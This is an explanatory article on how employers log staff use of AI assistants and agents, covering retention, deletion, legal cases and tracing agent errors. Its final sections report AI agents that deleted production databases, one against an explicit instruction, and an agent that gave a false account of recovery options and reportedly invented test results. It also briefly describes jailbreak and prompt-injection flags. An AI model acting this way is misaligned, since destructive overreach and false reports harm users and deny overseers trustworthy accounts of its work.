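# Logging employees' use of AI at work: benefits, costs, legal limits and ways to keep less

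## What enterprise AI logs are and why they are disputed

Enterprise AI logs are the records created when staff use an AI system their employer provides, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise. Depending on the settings, they show who used the system and when, what each person typed, what the system replied, and what it did on that person's behalf. Employers use them to investigate data leaks, trace mistakes and answer lawyers' requests for documents. The logs are disputed mostly because they can also show an employer what an employee did not know, was worried about or thought of a colleague.

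Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks its AI assistant to summarise a client's file before a call. The summary gives the wrong date for an earlier claim, and the handler repeats the mistake to the client. After lunch, in the same window, she asks how to deal with a manager who keeps correcting her in front of the team. She adds that she has been sleeping badly and may have been sharp with him in return.

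If the company keeps both exchanges, it can use the first when the client complains. Someone can compare the file with the summary and see whether the mistake was already in the file, came from the assistant or was made on the telephone. The second exchange is of little use to the company unless she later files a complaint against the manager. The company would then have her own statement that she had been sharp with him, along with a remark about her health that she never chose to make to her employer. A reviewer could also hold the first exchange against her by taking the request for a summary as a sign that she does not read her files. The second exchange could help her, because it is dated and shows that she was trying to settle the conflict before it became formal.

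It is hard to tell how often employers use AI logs in this way. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, wrote that nobody had yet shown an employer disciplining someone for the contents of prompts to an enterprise AI tool. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because disciplinary meetings are private and a dispute usually becomes public only when it reaches a court or tribunal. Employers have disciplined people over other workplace messages. Illingworth recounts that after a single report of misuse at BT's contact centre in Dundee, the company went through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. It took a year for both to win their unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553.

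### What the records contain

An enterprise AI system is an AI assistant or agent that an employer provides and administers. OpenAI tells employees in *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete what they put into a work account.

A prompt is what a user types or uploads to an AI system, so if the claims handler attaches the client's file, the file is part of her prompt. The response is what the system returns. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as opening files, running code or sending messages. A tool call is a single request by an agent to another program. If the handler asked an agent to correct the date in the client's record and email an apology, it would make at least two tool calls. Logs of agents therefore contain actions as well as words, including actions under the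 handler's account that she may never have seen.

A content log holds the text of prompts and responses. A metadata log records who used which system, when, and on which files, without the text. For the claims handler, a metadata log would show that she used the assistant twice that day and opened the client's file the first time. An investigator could use it to check whether she had a work reason to open the file, but not to find out where the wrong date came from. It would reveal nothing about the manager. Metadata can still be sensitive, since a file name like "grievance draft" suggests that an employee is preparing a complaint, but it reveals much less than content does. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators of the AI assistant Claude, warns that metadata is the wrong answer when someone asks for content.

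The retention period is how long an employer keeps a record before deleting it. Anthropic explains that in Claude's enterprise version, this setting applies to the whole organisation. An employer that wants to keep the exchange about the client's file for a year will therefore tend to keep the question about the manager just as long, unless it makes an effort to separate them.

### Recording, keeping, searching and reading

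Disputes over AI logs involve four different acts, each of which can happen without the next. An employee who complains that the company reads everyone's chats and an IT department that says nobody does can therefore both be telling the truth as they understand it.

Recording copies an exchange as it happens, and administrators cannot fill gaps later, so Anthropic tells them to switch recording on before staff get access. This is the main argument for recording broadly, before anyone knows what they will need to look up.

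Keeping means leaving the copy in place. It creates most of the danger in the handler's second exchange, because the text does her no harm until she complains about the manager months later. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, the remark about her temper will be gone before she complains. But the faulty summary will also be gone if the client takes 60 days to notice the mistake.

In a machine search, software scans the text for patterns, such as card numbers or a client's name. Nobody needs to see the conversations that do not match. The software can also search without keeping a content log, by checking each prompt before it reaches the AI system, letting it through or blocking it, and then discarding the text.

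Reading, the last step, means that a person opens the exchange, and it can have legal consequences. In a British case, managers at Thermoelectric Conversion Systems read extensive personal WhatsApp conversations on the work computer of a finance administrator, Ms K L Coleman, and used them in disciplinary proceedings. She resigned, and an employment tribunal treated the resignation as an unfair dismissal and awarded her about £8,000, according to HR Grapevine's *Employee unfairly dismissed after boss read WhatsApp messages about 'steamy' audiobook* (2026). The judge accepted that the managers had a legitimate purpose in looking for work material on the computer. But he held that this did not justify reading messages that were obviously personal, according to GB News's *Finance worker wins £8,000 payout after quitting her job*.

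AI providers draw a similar line for their own staff. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives some business customers a log entry, with a reason code, whenever an Anthropic employee views their content. Automated safety checks create no such entry, so an empty list means that no person at Anthropic looked, while machines may have processed everything. (The service does not cover Claude Enterprise accounts, the kind an office worker would normally have.)

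Employees can take only limited reassurance from having their logs searched by a machine rather than read by a person, because a search often selects the conversations that someone then reads. Using logs for security also requires human review. Anthropic tells administrators that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". An employer that defends its logs as protection against misuse therefore needs someone to read some of them, and cannot fully answer employees' concerns by saying that nobody looks.

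Monitoring here means collecting or reviewing records about identifiable workers, so a content log kept under employees' names counts as monitoring even if nobody opens it.

### How an AI conversation differs from email or web history

Employers could inspect email and browsing long before AI assistants arrived, and other digital tracking of workers spread widely during the coronavirus pandemic, according to *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That makes it fair to ask what AI logs add to existing monitoring.

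A conversation with an AI assistant often records an employee's reasoning, such as a first draft of a letter that calls a client "impossible", or a question that someone ten years into a job would rather not ask a colleague. Emails and browsing histories usually reveal less, because most people write an email with its recipient in mind and a browsing history holds only addresses and search terms. Casey and Raven (2026) observe in *A wAIver of privilege?*, an article for the law firm Linklaters, that people are sometimes more personal, transparent or conversational with AI than in emails or web searches. They suggest that employers ask staff to imagine hearing the prompt read out in a tribunal.

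Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries for its 2025 work trends report, and Quartz reported that 17% turned to AI because they feared judgement and liked that it felt private. The most common reasons were constant availability (42%) and speed and quality (30%), according to ITPro's account of the same survey, *Microsoft: get used to working with AI-powered "digital colleagues"*. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and Qu, which found that workers who asked AI for help felt more autonomous and less indebted than those who asked a colleague, and that this led them to ask AI more in future. Admitting ignorance to a colleague can leave a worker feeling judged or indebted, and using an assistant seems to avoid this. If the employer logs the content of those requests, however, other people may read them without the employee knowing.

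The difference from email is one of degree, since BT's Teams messages show that people write unguarded things to colleagues too. But AI conversations are also unusual as evidence because the assistant writes half of each one. If it replies that the manager's conduct "may amount to bullying", that sentence is recorded under the claims handler's name. What she types is not reliable evidence of what she believes either. People try out arguments they do not hold, ask the assistant to play an angry customer, or paste in text that somebody else wrote, and someone reading the log months later may not notice.

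OpenAI advises employees to use a personal account for non-work activity. This works for holiday plans and job applications, but not for the question about the manager, which concerns work and which the employee may be unable to explain without mentioning a client or a project. Entering those details in her personal account would be shadow AI (using AI tools for work when the employer has not approved them or cannot see them), and could cause the kind of leak that the company keeps logs to find.

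### Who wants what from the logs

Security staff want to know what data has left the organisation and who sent it. In the autumn of 2025, employees of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI websites. According to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (2026), the council discovered this through a sample check of its outgoing traffic and said it could not determine how much data had been uploaded. The Dutch broadcaster NOS later put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in a single month. With a full record, the council could have told the people affected what data it had lost. A log inside an enterprise AI system would not have covered uploads to public sites, although having an approved tool might have kept some staff from using those sites.

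Lawyers find AI logs useful because they can search them for evidence, but worry that an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain them. In *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), OpenAI promoted its interface for exporting conversations and uploaded files partly for eDiscovery, which means searching and exporting stored electronic records for a lawsuit or an investigation. It also named data loss prevention (DLP), software that detects or blocks sensitive data leaving an organisation. The other side may ask for whatever the company has kept, and Casey and Raven remind employers that prompts and outputs may be disclosed this way.

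Managers are responsible for their staff's work, so they have reason to want errors traced. West Midlands Police in England had to admit that a false claim in its case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match came from Microsoft Copilot. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable had by then repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI. Searching logged prompts is one way to check such a statement before making it. But managers also evaluate employees, and it is tempting to use logs kept for tracing errors for that too. The Associated Press spoke to a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and then questioned in performance reviews why she took so long with patients. An employer could easily use AI logs in the same way, by counting someone's prompts or reading them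 for signs of incompetence.

Employees have more than privacy at stake, because a log can clear the claims handler by showing that the wrong date came from the assistant. But they need to know the terms of logging, and these have been confusing. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that until late May 2026 OpenAI's enterprise privacy page included the sentence "only end users can view their conversations". Under the new wording, administrators can view, export and delete them. OpenAI had offered workspace owners a way to export conversations since 2024, so employees who trusted the old sentence were already mistaken.

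Unions and other workers' organisations want a say before the system goes live. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that AI lets employers assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. She also said that many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them. A British government consultation that closed on 30 September 2026 included a duty to consult unions before deployment among its options. Unions also have a more direct interest, because if a member drafts a grievance with the company's assistant, the employer may be able to read it before it is submitted.

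The clients have no account and usually don't know that they are in the log. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) points out that using ChatGPT for work can expose patients and customers as well as the user, and gives an invented example of a prompt containing a heart patient's name, date of birth, test results and treatment. A content log adds another copy of this information, but it may also be the only way to tell the patient afterwards where the data went.

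The AI provider sells logging to employers, many of whom could not buy the product without it. It also has its own reasons to examine content, such as detecting abuse. Employees seem to be aware of the provider's involvement. *Workplace Surveillance in the Age of Generative AI Platforms* (Rivera Jimenez, Marabelli and Proudfoot, 2025) drew on 50 interviews during a pilot project in a private organisation and concluded that staff saw the platform as an additional party to workplace surveillance. Earlier research had treated such surveillance as a relationship between two humans.

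### The scale of the problem

If a company's 10,000 employees each sent 20 prompts a day, its AI system would receive 200,000 prompts a day. These are round, hypothetical figures to illustrate the scale.

If a reviewer needs one minute for each prompt and its response, reading a single day's log takes about 3,333 hours, or a full working day for some 417 people. The company will not do that, but it can sample the log, search it by machine or leave it unread until something happens. A reviewer could, however, read one employee's log for a whole year, with 5,000 prompts over 250 working days, in a little over ten working days. Searching for her manager's name might shorten that to an afternoon.

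## How prompts and responses are recorded, stored and opened

Suppose the claims handler's company uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When she asks it to summarise the client's file, Microsoft makes two records. An audit record shows that the exchange took place and which file Copilot opened. The text of her prompt and Copilot's response is stored separately, in a hidden folder in her mailbox. An employer can therefore truthfully say that its Copilot audit log contains no conversations, even though it keeps every conversation in employees' mailboxes.

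### The Copilot audit record

Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, creates the audit record automatically when an organisation has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, the record lists the user, the time, the program they were working in, and the files, emails or sites that Copilot used for its answer. For each file, it includes the name, the address, what Copilot did with it (such as reading or modifying it) and its sensitivity label, a tag like "Confidential" that companies attach to documents.

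The record can also contain flags for possible attacks. One marks a prompt that looks like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the AI out of its safety rules. Another marks a file that seems to contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document so that an AI system will obey it as an instruction. Because the injection flag is attached to the file rather than the user's prompt, an investigator could see that planted instructions came from a client's letter and not from the handler.

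The unified audit log records a Copilot conversation only as message numbers, although Microsoft has described this inconsistently. In its guide to using Purview with Copilot, Microsoft writes that prompts and responses "are captured in the unified audit log". On the company's security blog, Lepakshi (2025), in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, lists "prompt content" among the log's contents but later warns that a table filled from that log shows neither prompts nor responses. A Microsoft employee who writes as davidrobbins (2026) states in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that audit logs do not include the text.

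Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* prints the record's schema, the formal list of fields it can hold. Each message has an ID, a size, and a yes-or-no value that shows whether it is a prompt, but no field for its text. One sample record comes from someone using Copilot in Word with a document called AboutElephants.docx open. It gives the person's account, the time, a network address, a link to the document and two message numbers, but not what the person asked.

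The audit log records metadata about prompts and responses, not their text. People probably assume it includes the text because Purview's activity explorer screen shows the text alongside details from the audit log to anyone with the right permission.

Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default. Customers with its most expensive licences get a year for records from its email, file storage and sign-in services, but Copilot's records stay at 180 days unless the company changes the setting. With extra licences, the company can keep them for up to ten years. A longer period applies only to records made after the change, so if the client's complaint arrives in the fifth month, the company would need to export the existing record to keep it beyond 180 days.

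### The text in the mailbox

The hidden mailbox folder holds the handler's prompts and Copilot's answers. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery tools, since Microsoft did not design it for users or administrators to open directly. Because the folder belongs to the mailbox, a broad search of her email for a lawsuit will also return her Copilot conversations. davidrobbins points out that the person searching has to exclude them.

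A keyword search normally returns only the messages that contain the keyword. Since an answer often makes little sense without its question, investigators can turn on an option that adds the rest of the Copilot interaction from the 12 hours before and after each match. If the company's lawyers search for the client's name, they find the summary from the morning. With the option on, they would probably also collect the question about the manager, because the handler asked it in the same window after lunch.

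Some of what Copilot produces is stored outside the user's mailbox. Copilot Pages, documents that the AI drafts and the user edits, are kept in Microsoft's file storage, so a mailbox search doesn't find them. Copilot also saves "memories", facts about a user that it uses to personalise later answers. These remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, and neither retention policies nor legal holds apply to them. If Copilot had saved a note that the handler sleeps badly, deleting the chat would not remove it. She or an administrator would have to delete the note separately.

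According to Microsoft's published permissions table, even a Global Administrator, who has the widest control over a company's Microsoft systems, needs an additional content-viewer role to read prompts and responses in activity explorer. This separates running the system from reading what people type into it, but the separation is weak if the same administrator can also assign roles.

People and programs can also reach the text without this role. Staff who run eDiscovery searches get it from the mailbox, and software can collect it through an export interface released in June 2025 (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API*, 2025). According to Microsoft, a program can read all Copilot interactions across the office apps and the main chat once an administrator has approved a single permission. A company that wants to know who can read its employees' prompts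 has to check these programs as well as its list of role holders.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI gives business customers their records through its Compliance Platform, which supplies log files for the customer's own software to collect. The files can include the text of conversations, so this is a content log. OpenAI describes the log as immutable and append-only, meaning new entries go at the end and nobody can alter earlier ones. This makes it better evidence than a record an administrator could edit unnoticed. OpenAI says entries become available within minutes.

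OpenAI keeps the log for 30 days. An employer that wants to keep it longer has to download it continuously, and can then store its own copy indefinitely. If the handler's company used ChatGPT and downloaded everything, both the faulty summary and the question about the manager could stay on file for years. If it downloaded nothing, the chats might still be in her history after the log entries had gone.

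To collect the log, a program needs an Admin key, a kind of long password for software. Only a workspace owner, the most senior type of account, can give a key permission to read conversation messages. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* explains that ordinary administrators can still select narrower logs, such as the record of sign-ins. The owner approves the key, not each reading of the messages, so who sees the messages the program collects depends on the employer's own arrangements.

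Employees can lock individual chats with a PIN, but OpenAI still includes locked chats in the log. The PIN keeps out a colleague who sits down at the employee's computer, but not the employer. An employee who locks a question about her manager could easily assume that her employer can't read it.

### Claude Enterprise and Gemini

Anthropic logs events separately from the text of chats, much as Microsoft does. The Activity Feed described in Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists actions such as signing in, starting a chat or uploading a file, but contains no prompts or responses. It goes back up to six years. To fetch prompts and responses, software needs a different key with permission to read user data. The same key gives access to transcripts of agents' work. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the organisation's Primary Owner can switch the interface on, and ordinary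 administrators do not see the settings page.

Claude Enterprise keeps the text of chats indefinitely unless the organisation sets a limit, which must be at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, a chat inside a project (a workspace with its own files and instructions) follows the project's limit instead of the one for chats. Projects also have no limit by default, so a company that sets a 90-day limit only for chats will keep the chats in its projects indefinitely.

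Google's log of how staff use Gemini goes back 180 days and holds no prompts either, but it is more specific than Copilot's audit record about the kind of help someone asked for. The actions listed in Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* include summarising a file, proofreading, and making a text more formal. Each entry includes the user's email address, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, so a manager with access could count how often an employee asks for help with grammar. Google has also added an entry to the email log for each time Gemini reads a message on a user's behalf (Google, 2025).

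Google Vault, the company's eDiscovery tool, gives access to the text of conversations in the Gemini app. In February 2025, Google (2025) made prompts and responses searchable by user and date. In June 2026, Google (2026) added rules for keeping conversations, as well as legal holds, which block deletion during a dispute. These do not cover Gemini features inside other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail. So the handler's request might leave a searchable conversation if she typed it into the Gemini app, but not if she used the button in her email.

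Without a Vault rule, the Gemini app saves conversations for 18 months by default. Administrators can choose 3 or 36 months instead, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. They can also turn history off, though Google may still store conversations for up to 72 hours. Users cannot change these settings. Gemini in other Workspace programs has separate deletion settings, and administrators can let users choose them, according to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*.

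### The four products compared

| Product | Text or metadata | Default retention | Who can open the text | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Metadata in the audit log, text in a hidden mailbox folder | Audit log: 180 days. Text: until the user deletes the chat or a company policy removes it | eDiscovery staff, people with a content-viewer role, approved programs | The chat history on screen does not show what the company still holds |
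| ChatGPT Enterprise | Both, through the Compliance Platform | 30 days on OpenAI's platform, without limit if the employer exports the log | Programs with a key that a workspace owner has approved, and whoever can use their output | OpenAI's help page says administrators may access, export, keep and delete content |
| Claude Enterprise | Metadata in the Activity Feed, text through a separate key | Activity Feed: six years. Text: indefinite | Programs with a key from an owner, and whoever can use their output | Anthropic's help page says users can delete their chats at any time |
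| Google Gemini app | Metadata in the Gemini log, text through Vault | Log: 180 days. Text: 18 months | Vault users with the necessary access | A notice in the app says administrators may still see temporary chats |

The retention column doesn't reliably show how long an employer has the text, because every company in the table lets customers change the period, export the data or both. ChatGPT Enterprise has the shortest listed period, but an employer that exports its log may keep conversations far longer than one that leaves Gemini set to 18 months.

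Google's notice has an advantage over a help page because employees see it when they may be about to type something private. The Copilot entry in the table comes from Microsoft's documentation for administrators, which most employees have no reason to read, so Copilot users will probably depend on their employer to explain what the tool keeps.

### What happens when an employee deletes a chat

Employers who need reliable records keep a compliance copy that employees cannot delete. Otherwise, someone who had leaked client data could destroy the evidence by deleting their chats. The compliance copy also keeps the handler's remark about her sleep, even if she regrets it and deletes it.

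Microsoft gives an example in which a company keeps Copilot messages for 30 days and then deletes them. A user sends a prompt on day 1 and removes it from Copilot after ten days. The message moves to another hidden folder, where eDiscovery searches can still find it. After day 30, it is permanently deleted, usually within about a week. A legal hold prevents permanent deletion while it lasts.

Messages can also outlast the period an employer sets. A policy that deletes messages after one day can take up to 16 days, because Microsoft's system checks the folders only periodically. If an employee leaves the company, messages covered by a retention policy go into an inactive mailbox, where investigators can still search them.

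Google may keep a Gemini conversation after the user deletes it. Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App* explains that at a company without Vault for Gemini, Google deletes a conversation when the user deletes it, and does not log temporary chats. If the company has Vault rules, Google hides the deleted conversation from the user but keeps it for as long as the rules require. It also logs temporary chats. Users see a notice that their activity "might still be visible to your Google Workspace domain admins or Vault users".

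A new retention rule can take up to 24 hours to come into force. According to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, Vault does not keep messages that users delete during that time. After a rule expires, Google needs at least 30 days to remove the messages from all its systems.

Claude Enterprise gives the employee more control. When a user deletes a chat, the employer can still use its software to see that the chat existed and when it was deleted, but can no longer get the text from Anthropic. If the company had not already copied her chats, the handler could permanently delete her question about the manager. She could also delete the faulty summary, leaving the company unable to show the client where the wrong date came from. Anthropic advises customers to export anything they must keep while it is still available. Anthropic itself may keep content that its safety systems have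 flagged.

ChatGPT Enterprise works more like Microsoft's arrangement. If an employee deletes a conversation from the chat window, it should stay in the log for the rest of the 30 days, because nobody can change earlier entries. Any copy the employer has downloaded also remains.

### Recording in the browser, on the network and on the device

All four products record on the provider's servers. They capture what employees do in their work accounts, whether at the office or at home, but nothing they type into another company's chatbot. An employer that wants to see shadow AI use has to record it elsewhere, such as on work devices or the company network.

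A browser extension, or a control built into the browser, can read a prompt as the employee types it and block it before it is sent. It works only in browsers that the company manages and misses separate desktop apps. It may also miss the chatbot's responses. On AI sites that the company does not manage, for example, Microsoft's tool for its Edge browser records only the text of prompts. If the handler had pasted the client's file into such a site, the company could find out which data had been sent but not whether the chatbot had supplied the wrong date.

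A network gateway is a checkpoint that the company's internet traffic passes through. It can cover every browser and program on a connection, including ones the company did not know about. But AI sites encrypt their traffic, so the gateway must decrypt it to read a prompt. Otherwise it shows little more than which site someone visited and how much data they sent. Traffic from a private phone on a mobile network does not pass through the gateway. Eindhoven's council found its employees' uploads by checking its internet traffic.

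Software on the device can track files and copied text before they are encrypted. On Windows computers enrolled in Purview, Microsoft offers controls that warn or stop an employee who tries to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT. Such software is better suited to showing which document the text came from than what the chatbot did with it. It can also monitor more of an employee's day than a log inside an AI system can, because people use the same clipboard and files for everything else.

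Microsoft's retention policies can also cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, if the company has chosen to capture content from them. The captured messages go into the same hidden folder in the employee's work mailbox as Copilot conversations. This weakens OpenAI's advice to use a personal account for non-work activity, because a work computer with such capture tools may still give the employer a copy of a conversation that isn't in its ChatGPT log.

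Microsoft includes audit records of its own Copilot products in the normal subscription, but charges by the number of records for other companies' AI apps. A company on a tight budget may therefore know much more about employees who use the approved Copilot assistant than about those who use other AI apps.

### Copies in security and archive systems

A security team that watches dozens of programs usually sends all their logs to a security information and event management system (SIEM) rather than opening each one separately. The SIEM combines records from many sources and looks for signs of an attack. An analyst using it might notice that someone signed in from an unusual country and then asked Copilot to open 40 confidential files, two events that might not look alarming in separate logs.

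Microsoft advertises a connector that copies Copilot's audit records into Sentinel, its own SIEM, so that security staff no longer need to visit Purview to see them. These copies hold metadata, but the text can be collected separately. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes collecting the metadata through Microsoft's reporting interface and the prompts from eDiscovery exports. Google customers can copy their Gemini logs to BigQuery, a database for large-scale analysis, according to Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025).

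OpenAI lists more than a dozen companies whose archive and security products connect to its Compliance Platform. OpenAI says only Relativity, which makes eDiscovery software, currently supports the updated logs of conversation messages. The others can receive other types of data, such as sign-in records. An employer told that its security product "connects to ChatGPT Enterprise" would need to ask which logs the product receives to find out whether it can read conversations.

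A connected product may also have its own rules about who can read what. The security company Check Point has one role for administrators who may view only high-risk prompts and another for those who may view every prompt its software classifies as sensitive. Removing someone's content-viewer role in Purview would not affect their access to prompts in a separate product like this one.

Each copy also follows its own deletion schedule. Suppose the handler's company deletes Copilot conversations after 30 days but exported hers on day 20 to an archive that keeps everything for seven years. Microsoft deletes its copy on schedule, and an administrator who checks Purview will find nothing. But her question about the manager stays in the archive until someone deletes it there too.

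## How the actions of AI agents are recorded and errors traced

When the claims handler asks for a summary, the transcript contains the whole result, because the result is the text on her screen. But if she asks an agent to correct a date in a client's record, the agent changes the claims database, and the transcript may contain only her request and the agent's reply, "I have corrected the date." The agent could give the same reply after changing another client's record by mistake.

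To find an agent's mistake, an investigator needs a record of what the agent did between the request and the reply. The agent's final message is weak evidence because the system that wrote it may also have made the mistake.

### What an agent's record should contain

The record should name the person who gave the agent the task. An agent often works through that person's account, so the claims database may list the handler as the author of a change whether she or the agent made it. Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files and programs, attaches the user's email address to its log entries and gives all entries from one prompt the same ID. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a company can use this ID to reconstruct everything the agent did in response to that prompt.

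The log should also identify the agent and its version, since an agent that worked well may start failing after someone edits its instructions or the provider replaces the underlying model. Microsoft logs when someone using Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, creates, publishes or shares an agent, or changes the agent's name or sign-in settings. An investigator can compare those dates with the date of the first error.

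The record should include the permissions the agent had when it acted. Administrators tend to tighten permissions after an accident, so someone who checks the settings later may wrongly conclude that the agent could not have made the change that caused it.

The record of each tool call needs the tool's name, the input the agent sent and the result it got back. If the log leaves out what a file contained when the agent read it, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the file or the file was wrong. Some products keep only part of this. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists a tool's input among the logged fields, but each piece of text in it is cut off after 512 characters and the whole input after about 4,000. For the result, it lists the size in bytes and whether the call succeeded, but not the text.

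The log entry for an approval should show who or what gave it, because "accept" does not always mean that a person looked at the action. Cowork's log separates actions that the user approved from those that went ahead under existing permissions. Users can also let Cowork approve actions automatically, in which case a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) may decide. Anthropic records the classifier's verdict in recent versions.

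Finally, the record should show the action's effect, ideally as the affected data before and after the change. This information should come from the claims database rather than the agent. A tool call reported as successful can still have changed the wrong client's record, because "success" means only that the database carried out the request.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records software produces, so a company can collect logs from different suppliers in one place. Its conventions for generative AI divide an agent's work into spans. A span records one operation, such as running the agent or making a tool call, including when it started and ended.

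OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's ID, name and version, and for the conversation and the model. In the April 2026 version, the tables for agents have no field for the person who gave the task, the agent's permissions or any approval. Companies can add their own fields, but logs will then differ between companies on the points most likely to matter in a dispute.

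OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that software "SHOULD NOT capture" instructions, user messages and model outputs unless someone opts in. Recording tool inputs and results is also opt-in, with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's reasons include storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to users' text separately from access to technical data.

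A company that wants to keep the text can put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes. The handler's company could then let its technical staff see that the agent had read a client's letter, but let only an authorised investigator open it. Microsoft similarly keeps Copilot's audit records separate from the text, which is stored in users' mailboxes.

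Cowork exports its log through OpenTelemetry, and current versions also leave out the text unless the company asks for it. Some older versions of the desktop app send prompts and tool inputs by default, so Anthropic tells customers who want only metadata to set this explicitly.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Some field names will probably change, which would affect companies that build their error tracing on them.

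### Tracing a change to the wrong customer's record

Suppose the handler asks an agent to correct the date of Helen Ward's earlier claim. Ward has sent a letter with the right date and her client number. The agent changes the record of another client, Peter Lang. A full log of this invented case might look like this:

| Line | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Task | From the claims handler: "Correct Helen Ward's claim date to 14 March 2021, as in her letter" |
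| 2 | 14:02:11 | Agent starts | Claims agent, version 3.2. May read and change any client record. Changes need the user's approval |
| 3 | 14:02:14 | Tool call: read file | Input: ward_letter.pdf. Result: text of the letter, with client number 20417 |
| 4 | 14:02:19 | Tool call: open record | Input: 20471. Result: Peter Lang, claim dated 2 May 2021 |
| 5 | 14:02:26 | Approval | Screen showed "Change claim date for Peter Lang, 20471?" for two seconds. Handler accepted |
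| 6 | 14:02:27 | Tool call: change record | Input: 20471, claim date 14 March 2021. Result: success |
| 7 | 14:02:28 | Effect | Record 20471. Date before: 2 May 2021. Date after: 14 March 2021 |

The mistake begins between lines 3 and 4. The letter gives the number 20417, but the agent opened record 20471, so it misread the file or copied the number wrongly. The handler's instruction was correct. If she had typed 20471 in line 1, the agent could have made the same change by following her instruction. If Ward had written the wrong number in her letter, line 3 would show that neither the handler nor the agent had introduced the error.

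Line 2 shows that the agent's permissions were too broad, because it could change any client's record. If the company had limited it to the handler's own clients, and Lang was not one of them, the misreading would still have happened, but the database would have rejected the resulting change in line 6.

In line 5, the handler approved a change to Peter Lang's record two seconds after the question appeared, although she had asked for a change to Helen Ward's. This looks careless, but would look less so if the screen had shown only "Allow this change?", so the log needs to include what she saw as well as what she clicked. The company should also check how many approvals she gave that day. If she gave 80, it has more reason to redesign the process than to discipline her.

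Without the text, the log would show that someone gave the agent a task, the agent read a file and opened a record, the handler approved a change, and the change succeeded. The company could not tell whether she had typed the wrong number, the agent had misread the letter, or the approval screen had shown the wrong client. A company that follows OpenTelemetry's default without adding the text will often learn what kind of action went wrong but not why.

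An accident can have several of these causes at once. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes how the coding agent Claude Code destroyed an online course platform's live systems on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was adding a new website to the platform's existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping the two apart. Both relied on Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. The agent replaced the current file with an older one that listed the whole course platform. It then said it would delete everything in the file, and Grigorev let it, thinking this would remove only some duplicates.

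The deletion removed two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev called the accident his own fault and no longer lets agents run such commands. His account includes an unwise instruction, an outdated file, excessive permissions and a careless approval. A log can show the order of these, but someone still has to judge how much each mattered.

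That judgement can become a public dispute. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the event affected one service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon's explanation blames the engineer's access rather than its own product, but both explanations could be true, because the agent could have made a bad choice that narrower permissions would have blocked.

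### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

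The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it anyway and was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

The conversation shows what the agent told Lemkin, and the recovery proved it wrong, but neither shows why the agent gave that answer. A log of its tool calls could show whether it had first tried a rollback or opened the documentation, but an investigator would still have to infer the reason. The agent also reportedly invented test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. An employer checking software written by an agent therefore needs the testing program's own output, because the agent's summary of the tests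 may be false.

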